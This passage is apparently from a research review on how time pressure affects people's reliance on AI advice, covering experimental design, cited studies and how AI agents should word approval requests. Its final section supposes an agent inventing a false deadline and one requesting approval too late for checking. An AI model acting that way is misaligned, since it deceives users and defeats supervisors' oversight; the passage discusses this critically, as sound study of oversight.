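Players state their beliefs during both blocks. In the first block, comparing C and D with A and B shows how a deadline affects people who are new to the agent. In the second, comparing B with A shows how a deadline affects people who have already worked with the agent without one, and comparing C with A shows whether the effects of a hurried start last after the deadline is removed. Shajari and colleagues used only schedules B and C and asked about self-confidence once, at the end, so they couldn't make any of these comparisons.

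The two levels of reliability show whether beliefs follow how good the agent is. Suppose players expect the following number of right plans in every ten:

| | 60% agent | 90% agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried players | 6.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Hurried players | 7.2 | 8.0 | 7.6 |

Average trust is almost the same for hurried and unhurried players, so an experiment that measured only the average would show no effect of urgency. But hurried players' trust follows reliability much less closely. They see a difference of only 0.8 between the agents, when the true difference is 3. Unhurried players see a difference of 2.

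### How tight the limit should be

A five-second limit may be far too short for one player and generous for another, so each player's limit depends on their own speed. Players first choose directions on 20 paused boards at their own pace, before they encounter the agent. The limit for their first answer is then half their median time on those boards. Someone who usually takes 4 seconds gets 2, and someone who usually takes 1.6 seconds gets 0.8.

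The time limit for the final answer has to be based on how long other people took in a pilot study. If the players themselves practised this step without a limit, they would all have met the agent before facing a deadline.

Players get faster with practice, so a limit that is tight at first may later be easy to meet. The pilot can measure how much players speed up without a time limit, and experimenters can shorten the limit by the same proportion.

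Every ten prompts, players also rate how pressed for time they felt. If the hurried players don't feel more pressed than the others, the experiment hasn't tested urgency. But researchers shouldn't drop the hurried players who felt no pressure. They may be the most skilled or confident players, and without them the two groups would no longer be comparable.

A visible countdown may affect people even when they have plenty of time, as Gonthier found using reasoning puzzles with a generous time limit. Adding a group whose countdown allows three times their usual time would show how much of the effect comes from the clock alone.

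### Finding the right answer in a game

To score an answer, researchers need to know which move was best. A computer can load the saved position, make one of the possible moves and let the agent play on for 20 seconds, then repeat this hundreds of times for each move. The same agent should play on after every move, because it will have to carry out the advice and may not be able to follow up a clever route.

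Suppose 400 runs of each move give these average scores, after subtracting a penalty for losing a life:

| Move | Average score |
|---|---|
| Left | 620 |
| Up | 600 |
| Right | 410 |

If single runs have a standard deviation of 300 points, each average has a standard error of 300/√400 = 15 points. The difference between two averages has a standard error of about 21, so differences smaller than about 42 points could easily be chance. Left and up are too close to separate, but right is clearly worse.

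With 10,000 runs, the computer could detect a 20-point difference between moving left and moving up, but it would be harsh to call the slightly worse move a mistake. It's better to decide beforehand that any move within, say, 100 points of the best counts as right. The same rule then applies to the player's first answer, the agent's plan and the final answer. Researchers should leave out positions where every move counts as right, just as Anderson and colleagues left out chess positions where no move could be an error.

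Chess would allow exact scoring. For positions with six or fewer pieces, computer-generated tables called tablebases give the result of perfect play. Anderson and colleagues count a move as an error if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They prefer this measure to ordinary chess programs, which may rank one move above another even when both lead to the same result.

Chess also suits the two-step procedure. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 100 people who solved 30 chess puzzles with an AI, choosing their own move first each time. But many people can't play chess, whereas almost anyone can learn Pac-Man in a minute.

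### When to ask about trust and self-confidence

Questions during a prompt would use up the time that the experiment is trying to control. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, solved a similar problem in a driving simulator by pausing it at red lights and stop signs to ask drivers about their trust, mental workload and sense of risk. In the game, a pause after every ten prompts would do the same job. Players would answer three questions, once before they start and then at every pause:

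- On how many of the next ten prompts will the agent's plan be right?
- On how many would you find a right move yourself, in the time you have been getting?
- On how many would you find one with as much time as you liked?

The first question measures trust and the other two measure self-efficacy. Someone who answers 5 and 8 to the last two blames the deadline, while someone who answers 5 and 5 doubts their ability in general. Researchers can then check whether the 5 is accurate by measuring how often the player's first answers are right under the deadline.

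### Modelling how the beliefs change

With repeated ratings, researchers can also estimate how fast beliefs change. In Jeevanandam and Jain's model, trust at each step depends on trust at the previous step and on current conditions:

T(k+1) = aT(k) + b·d(k) + c

In their simulator, d was 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. In the game, d could be 1 with a deadline and 0 without one. Then b is the immediate effect of the deadline, a is the share of earlier trust that carries over, and c is a constant.

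Suppose a is 0.9 and b is −0.02, with trust on a scale from 0 to 1. A deadline would lower trust by 0.13 after 10 prompts and by almost 0.20, close to the full effect, after 40. If the deadline then ended, about a third of that fall would remain 10 prompts later. A short round could therefore miss part of the effect, and some of it could carry over into the next round. Blocks of 40 prompts reduce both problems if beliefs change at about this speed, which a pilot would have to check.

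Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model separately to each of 16 drivers. For most drivers, trust, perceived risk or both explained when they used the automation. The automation never failed, so the data can't show whether trust followed reliability. Models may also be less accurate when automation does fail. *Human-Robot Trust in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* reports that its model predicted when people would take a robot's advice, but did worse when the robot made mistakes.

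Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, tracked both trust and self-confidence in an online game where 340 people steered a penguin past obstacles as quickly as they could. Before each of ten trials, participants chose whether to turn on an assistant that adjusted how strongly the penguin responded to the mouse. After each trial, they rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100.

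In the model, trust and self-confidence can each be low or high, and each affects how the other changes. When self-confidence is high, the modeled chance that people use the assistant is 89% if their trust is high and 10% if it is low. When self-confidence is low, the chance is about 50% regardless of trust. If this is right, a deadline that lowers self-confidence could make reliance less predictable rather than simply increasing it.

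The model also predicted use of the assistant better than the difference between trust and self-confidence did. Given one trial in which the assistant was used and one in which it wasn't, the model would correctly tell them apart 72% of the time, compared with 58% for the simple difference. But the comparison favours the model, which has 152 adjustable parameters and was tested on the same people whose data were used to fit it. Williams and colleagues also used reliance to decide which of the model's states to call "high trust", so some of the link between trust and reliance comes from how they labelled the states.

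Players rated their self-confidence about 8 points lower after a trial with one collision than after a trial with none, and about 25 points lower after a trial with five. A deadline could therefore lower self-confidence simply by causing mistakes. To test this, another group could play without a time limit but with some of the ghosts hidden, so that they make as many mistakes as the hurried players. If the hurried players still lose more self-confidence, the cause must be something about the deadline other than the mistakes.

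### Counting unanswered prompts

When time runs out, the agent carries out its own plan. Players could therefore accept a plan by doing nothing, so they should lose points for missing a prompt.

Suppose that in 100 trials, hurried players first answer correctly and the agent then shows them a wrong plan. They accept the plan in 45 trials, reject it in 40 and run out of time in 15. Unhurried players accept the wrong plan in 50 out of 100 such trials.

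| Treatment of missed prompts | Hurried players' acceptance | Difference from unhurried players |
|---|---|---|
| Count as rejected | 45% | −5 points |
| Leave out | 53% | +3 points |
| Count as accepted | 60% | +10 points |

As with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the apparent effect of the deadline depends on how researchers count missed answers. Leaving them out can bias the result, because people probably miss more of the hard ones. Researchers should report missed prompts separately and show the result under all three treatments. The game can also record keys that players press just after the limit, which would show what many of them were about to do. If a pilot produces many missed prompts, the limit is too tight for the experiment to show much about how people use advice.

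### How many players

Suppose researchers want to estimate how often people accept wrong plans, to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of independent trials they need is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.10²

where p is the true acceptance rate. The result is largest when p is 0.5, which gives 96. With an agent that is wrong 8% of the time, as in the face-matching experiment, 96 wrong plans take 1,200 prompts in each condition.

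Even that is too few, because one person's answers tend to be alike. If each player sees m wrong plans and the correlation between a player's responses to them is ρ, the number of trials has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10 wrong plans per player and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the researchers need about 270 wrong plans and 3,400 prompts.

Comparing two conditions takes more again. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in acceptance requires about 392 independent trials in each.

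Measuring beliefs requires fewer trials, because every player can state one. If players' ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, about 500 players (63 for each combination of schedule and agent) would give an 80% chance of detecting that a deadline narrows the gap in trust between the two agents by 10 points.

The same players would provide less certain evidence about overreliance in the first block. If their first answer is right on 60% of the prompts with wrong plans, their responses to the 60% agent would be equivalent to about 445 independent trials per condition, enough to detect a 10-point difference. Their responses to the 90% agent would be equivalent to about 236, enough to detect only a 13-point difference.

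Testing the same people with and without a deadline would need fewer participants than testing separate groups. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure raised pathologists' reliance score by 0.06, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.13. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 35 people if everyone works under both conditions, but about 75 in each of two separate groups. With 20 per group, as Padmakumar and colleagues used, researchers would detect it only about three times in ten. However, people may carry habits from one condition into the other, so the larger, separate groups are worth recruiting if the aim is to separate the effect of urgency from the effect of condition order.

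### Why not make the agent wrong more often?

An agent that is wrong 40% of the time instead of 8% would produce 96 wrong plans in only 240 prompts, but frequent errors also reduce trust. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) explains that failures affect trust much more than successes do. If trust rises by 1 point after a success and falls by 5 after a failure, ten prompts with a 90% accurate agent raise it by 4 points, while ten with a 60% accurate agent lower it by 14. Players would soon be deciding whether to follow an agent they distrust, so the results would be hard to apply to a passport officer whose system is nearly always right.

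Trust doesn't always fall when an aid becomes less reliable. It didn't change when Holland and colleagues lowered an aid's reliability from 100% to 50%, perhaps because participants got no feedback. The proposed game gives feedback, so trust is more likely to fall.

A better way to study rare errors is to recruit more players and show each of them only a few errors. With the correlation of 0.2, showing 100 people one wrong plan each is equivalent to 100 independent trials, but showing ten people ten each is equivalent to only 36.

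### What a game leaves out

The results may depend on what people think is at stake, and losing points in Pac-Man is less serious than losing a patient. Robinette and colleagues compared two kinds of stakes in their maze, where participants chose whether a robot would guide them. Some of the robots took a long detour or stopped in the wrong place. In one experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds. In the other, 129 people had to act as they would in a real emergency, and "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds.

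Among people whose robot had failed, 70% in the bonus experiment used it again, though only 40% said they trusted it. In the emergency, about half used it again and just over a third trusted it. In the bonus experiment, many who used a robot they didn't trust said they were curious. Pac-Man players might also follow an agent out of curiosity, so researchers should ask some of them why they followed it.

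These experiments don't isolate urgency, since everyone had a clock and the emergency robot also looked different. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports a very different result from a more realistic emergency, staged in a real building with artificial smoke and fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform poorly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* suggests that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports other explanations from the researchers, such as politeness or a belief that following the robot was part of the experiment. Nobody faced the same choice without an alarm, so the role of urgency remains unclear.

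Players also don't have to answer for their decisions. A passport officer may have to explain a mistake to a supervisor, which could make them check the AI more carefully or follow it because that is easier to defend. Researchers could test this by telling half the players that they will have to justify some of their choices afterwards.

A single session can't show the effects of months of hurried work. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) distinguishes the short, intense stress of an emergency from the chronic stress that builds up over a career in emergency medicine. A game can produce only a mild form of the short, intense kind. Weekly sessions would at least show whether a loss of self-confidence fades or grows as people get used to deadlines.

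Expertise would be easier to study in the chess version. Anderson and colleagues used players' Elo ratings, a standard measure of chess strength, and found that even the best players in the world make errors in positions with six or fewer pieces. Researchers could therefore give beginners and experts the same task and score both exactly. But strong players know that computers play far better than they do, so they may trust an AI more from the start than experts in other fields would.

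## What helps people rely well on an AI when time is short?

Many remedies for poor reliance on AI work by making people think for longer, which is a problem when they have only a few seconds. Researchers have tested only some remedies under time pressure, and success without it is weak evidence that a remedy will work when people must decide quickly.

A remedy can also help people under time pressure without reducing the harm that time pressure does. Suppose a deadline cuts the share of correct decisions from 80% to 70%, and a better display raises both figures by 6 points. The deadline still lowers accuracy by 10 points, but the display is well worth having because people under the deadline now get 76% of decisions right.

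### Showing how the AI reached its advice

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had participants assign uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice, with either 12 or 25 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. A more transparent display improved their accuracy and raised their trust, but did not reduce the harm from having less time. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure affects how people process even very transparent information.

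In a later experiment with the same kind of task, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*) had 131 students choose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them. The basic display showed how much weight the automation gave to each factor. The transparent display also showed how the automation had made its calculations, which environmental conditions it had considered and how these affected each plan. A student could therefore check a single step, such as whether the automation had overlooked a condition marked on the map.

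The students' aid was right 75% of the time. The transparent display made their decisions faster and more accurate and lowered their workload, so it doesn't seem to need extra time to be useful. However, the experiment did not compare time limits.

However, transparency may do little to protect people from the AI's mistakes. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, transparency helped more by getting people to accept right advice than by getting them to reject wrong advice, and it made them more willing to agree with the AI in general. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

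### Written explanations, money and a visible clock

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested explanations together with time limits and incentives. Using the two-step procedure, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are right only about 55% of the time on this task, and the researchers picked reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. One group saw only the AI's verdict. A second group also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and a third read a short explanation by ChatGPT.

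Everyone worked under three payment schemes. In the basic scheme, each right answer earned 50 cents. In the second, each wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the third, right answers earned 50 cents only if people gave them within 30 seconds, and a timer showed the time left.

Under the basic scheme, ChatGPT's explanations helped people correct their own mistakes and keep their right answers when the AI was wrong. With the timer, people did significantly worse on both measures, and the explanations no longer helped. These results suggest that people became worse at telling right advice from wrong. Haduong and Smith instead conclude that the pressure made people rely on the AI more, but people who simply relied on it more should have corrected more of their own mistakes, and they corrected fewer.

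ChatGPT wrote each explanation to justify a verdict it was given, and could have justified the opposite verdict just as easily. The explanations may have helped because careful readers could notice when the reasons were forced, as when one explanation called a review fake for praising the hotel too much. Readers in a hurry may see that there are reasons without noticing whether they are forced.

People spent about 30 seconds on each review without the timer, so the limit should have been enough for many of their decisions. With the timer, they averaged 20 seconds, although they could have spent longer on many reviews without losing the bonus. Gonthier found similar rushing under a generous limit in his reasoning puzzles. Hiding the countdown, or telling people that they usually have time to check, might therefore be an easy remedy, but Haduong and Smith tested neither.

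The threat of losing 80 cents made people take 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Extra effort may not help much on a task where most people are close to guessing. Money seemed to help more in Shaw and Nave's untimed puzzles, where people also got feedback after every answer.

### Giving the advice before or after the person's own answer

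Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments suggested that advice protects hurried people better when it comes after they have inspected the bag themselves. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared, in one experiment, advice given before and after people made their own judgment, and found that each order has a drawback.

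The 316 participants played doctors who treated sick aliens for 20 minutes. Each alien was a logic puzzle that players solved by using a set of rules to choose one of several medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but less effective one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a less effective one about 20% and a wrong one about 20%, so it scored 0.70 on average. Half the players saw a timer with a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien, which they could exceed. The table leaves out a group that received a mixture of the kinds of help.

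| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when the medicine it recommended was wrong or not the best. The timer significantly increased overreliance when the advice came first. But with either kind of advice, the timer lowered scores by 0.03, compared with 0.15 for players who had no AI. Even under time pressure, players with advice scored slightly higher than the AI alone.

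The best time to show the AI's advice depends on whether speed or accuracy matters more. At these average speeds, a hurried player who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points. A player who answered before seeing it would treat about 22 aliens and earn about 17 points, but would miss out on fewer points through poor prescriptions (about 5, compared with about 8). Showing the advice first is better if untreated patients come to serious harm, and showing it second is better if a wrong medicine is much worse than a delay.

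People may not become careful again as soon as the timer is removed. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off every five minutes for 159 people. Once people had worked with the timer, they kept working fast in the blocks without it, much as Rice's students kept following their aid after the pressure ended.

A system can also slow people down by making them wait before they answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that forced pauses reduced overreliance when the system inserted them selectively. Under a deadline, however, a pause uses up part of the available time. Pausing for three of ten seconds could be worthwhile if the person uses the pause to examine the case, but not if they only wait for the button to work.

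### Matching the help to the person

People also differ in how readily they follow wrong advice. Swaroop and colleagues found that those who overrelied more in the first half of a session usually did so in the second half too. Among the hurried players who had received a mixture of advice first, advice second and no advice, the half who overrelied more scored about 55% on hard puzzles with advice first and 70% with advice second. On the same puzzles, the other half did equally well either way and were faster with advice first. This comparison was exploratory, and each half contained only about 23 people.

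Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tested whether the AI could adapt to each person during a session. They used "probe" questions, which were easy puzzles paired with deliberately wrong AI advice. Among 147 people, answers to two probes predicted with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the half who overrelied more. This figure is probably too high, because the overreliance measure used to divide people into halves seems to include their answers to the probes.

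In the next experiment, 526 people spent about six minutes answering two probes and then received one of four kinds of help. Everyone worked with timers. Overreliers who got help designed for them saw the advice first when the AI was certain and saw no advice when it was uncertain. The help designed for the others usually showed the advice first, even when the AI was uncertain. The table gives people's average scores relative to the AI's, in percentage points.

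| Kind of help | Overreliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for their own group | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Designed for the other group | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Advice always first | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mixture | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Matching the help to the person clearly benefited the overreliers. Over everyone, it did no better than always showing the advice first.

Participants who were not overreliers scored 8 points above the AI and took about 40 seconds per alien when they received the help designed for overreliers. With the help designed for their own group, they scored 5 points above the AI and took about 51 seconds. Hiding advice whenever the AI is uncertain might therefore suit both groups, with no need for probes.

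But the experiment gave this policy an unrealistic advantage. The AI counted as uncertain exactly when the medicine it recommended was wrong, so overreliers never saw wrong advice after the probes. A real AI is sometimes sure of wrong answers and unsure of right ones, so hiding its uncertain answers would leave some mistakes on the screen and remove some good advice.

Showing advice less often can also make people follow it more. In the first of these two papers, players without a timer overrelied more on advice shown first when they saw it on only some puzzles. Swaroop and colleagues found no such effect among players with a timer, perhaps because they already overrelied so much.

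What people see early on may shape how they use an AI later. Among people who overrelied less, those who kept getting a random mixture of help accepted 18% of wrong recommendations in the second half of the session, compared with 41% for those who had switched to the help designed for them. Swaroop and colleagues found this difference only in an exploratory analysis, but working sometimes alone and sometimes with advice may teach people to check the advice.

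A hospital can't use probes that give doctors deliberately wrong advice about real patients, but it could run them on old cases with known outcomes. Swaroop and colleagues mention that airport baggage screening already uses similar tests to keep staff vigilant.

### Telling people how sure the AI is

A confidence label takes little time to read and could show a hurried person which answers to check. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each and no time limit. The participants followed the two-step procedure, and each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right on ten of the puzzles.

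On eight puzzles, right advice was labeled high confidence and wrong advice was labeled low confidence. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the labels were misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. People were more likely to accept wrong advice if it was labeled high confidence, and to reject right advice if it was labeled low confidence.

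Calibration is a property of many answers together, although Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" to describe two sets of puzzles. An AI that is right on 80% of its high-confidence answers can be perfectly calibrated even though the other 20% are wrong, so its users would meet both kinds of puzzle. If the confidence label suited the advice in 80% of cases and the gains for each kind of puzzle stayed the same, users would gain about 16 points on average (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2). Every piece of advice in the study had a label, so the results can't show whether labels are better than no labels.

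Tatasciore and colleagues did make that comparison in their vehicle experiment. About half of the students saw whether the automation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and the labels brought no overall benefit. When the automation was only "somewhat" confident, students who saw the labels rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more right advice and took longer to decide. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar problem among pilots who used an aid for dealing with ice on their aircraft. Updated confidence information made the pilots less likely to follow the aid uncritically, but many adopted a rule of always disagreeing with it when its confidence was low.

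A label might help more if people used it to decide where to spend their time. Suppose the imaginary person from earlier, who is right 72% of the time after 5 seconds and 80% after 10, has 50 seconds for ten two-choice cases. They have help from an AI that is right 82% of the time overall and labels eight of its answers "sure" and two "unsure". If the labels are useful, the AI is right on 90% of the sure answers and 50% of the unsure ones, compared with 82% of both if the labels are meaningless. The person can spend 5 seconds on every case, or take 1 second to accept each sure answer and spend 21 seconds on each unsure one.

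| Final answers that are right | Useful labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds on every case | 87% | 84% |
| 1 second on sure cases, 21 on unsure ones | 90% | 84% |

These figures assume that the person knows how informative the labels are and weighs the AI's answer against their own evidence as well as possible. Useful labels then help in both rows, and they help more when the person moves time to the doubtful cases. Moving time this way works only when the pressure comes from the total workload, as at passport control. If each case has its own 5-second deadline, the time saved on one can't go to another.

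*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time when the AI was less confident. Swaroop and colleagues report that the extra time made people less likely to accept the AI's recommendation when it conflicted with what they knew.

### Calibrating people's self-confidence

Even a well-calibrated AI can't show people how good their own judgment is. Ma and colleagues tried to help people assess this more accurately, though without time pressure. In one of their studies, 241 people predicted from personal details whether someone had a high income, and rated their confidence in each prediction. One group first had to name something that might make their answer wrong. Another group placed bets on their answers. A third practised on 20 extra cases with feedback on their accuracy and confidence, and a control group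 did none of these.

All three methods improved accuracy, but only naming a reason for doubt and the feedback session improved calibration. People found naming reasons mentally demanding and tended to like it less. Ma and colleagues consider this method unsuitable for quick decisions. The feedback session also takes time, but it happens before the work starts.

They then gave 117 people an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. People who had completed the feedback session sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, more often than people who hadn't. They also made better first and final decisions and showed less underreliance, but no less overreliance. When the AI's confidence was misleading, they made more mistakes than people without the session because they took its confidence seriously.

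The lower underreliance may not reflect better use of the advice. Ma and colleagues counted every final answer that differed from a correct recommendation as underreliance, so better first answers alone would lower it. In cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, final accuracy was not significantly better. The feedback group had also seen 20 more cases with the answers, so they may simply have learned the task.

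To rely well on an AI under a deadline, people also need to learn how accurate they are at the speed the deadline requires, so it should matter how fast they answer while getting feedback. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time with 10 seconds to answer but only 65% with 2, and the AI is right 75% of the time. Feedback on their 10-second answers would teach them, correctly, that they are more accurate than the AI. If they kept that belief when they had only 2 seconds, they would overrule the AI far too often.

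The Pac-Man results suggest that it may help to let people get to know an AI before they face a deadline. Training might therefore start with unhurried practice with the AI, then move to hurried practice with feedback. No experiment described here has tested that sequence.

People can also rehearse the checks themselves. *From 911 to Hospital* describes a simulated cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, although their communication, recall and overall performance got worse. Under pressure, people may keep to a fixed habit, such as always comparing the patient's name with the one on the AI's recommendation, more reliably than they follow a general instruction to think critically. The simulation did not involve an AI, so this too is an argument by analogy.

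### How the AI should ask

An AI agent that asks people for approval can increase or reduce time pressure. The experiments above mostly tested advice on set tasks, so the recommendations below about approval requests are arguments rather than findings.

Developers publish some relevant principles. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes expressing uncertainty, controlling side effects and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models, including honesty and not undermining appropriate human oversight.

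A false deadline would conflict with these principles. An agent that claims an offer expires in one minute, when it doesn't, deceives the user about something that matters to the decision. A true deadline can still leave too little time for judgment. If an agent spends an hour preparing a payment and asks for approval two seconds before the cut-off, the supervisor can approve it but can't check it properly. The agent should have asked earlier. These documents describe what developers want, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to theirs.

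A request should therefore say whether there is a deadline, what sets it and what will happen if nobody answers. The right default depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is right, W the cost of carrying out a wrong action, and D the cost of failing to carry out a right one in time. Going ahead without an answer has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p)W < pD

Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time and a missed action causes a loss of 1 unit. If the action is deleting files, and a wrong deletion causes a loss of 100 units, the expected loss is 5 units from going ahead and 0.95 from waiting, so the agent should wait. If the agent can restore the files from a backup, so that a wrong deletion causes a loss of only 5 units, the expected loss from going ahead falls to 0.25 and going ahead becomes the better default. The calculation relies on the agent's estimate of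 how likely it is to be right, so an overconfident agent would go ahead too often.

The agent also has to express its uncertainty briefly. Fregosi and colleagues used words instead of percentages because researchers disagree about whether 75% confidence is high or medium. But a hurried person needs to know what to check, and "low confidence" alone doesn't show that. The agent could write "Unsure: two customers have this name", which identifies the problem and takes a second or two to read.

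Finally, an agent can leave people more time for each request by asking less often. If a supervisor has five minutes an hour for approvals and an agent sends 40 requests, each gets 7.5 seconds. If the agent asks only about the ten actions that could do serious harm, each request gets 30 seconds. Similarly, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

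People may also stop reading requests if they get them often. Tatasciore and colleagues cite theories that people look for information only when they expect it to be worth the effort. A supervisor who has approved 200 harmless requests has little reason to expect a problem in the next one. If the agent asks only about serious actions, the supervisor has more reason to read each request, but nobody reviews the actions the agent wrongly classifies as minor. A person could later check a random sample of the actions classified as minor, when there is no time pressure.
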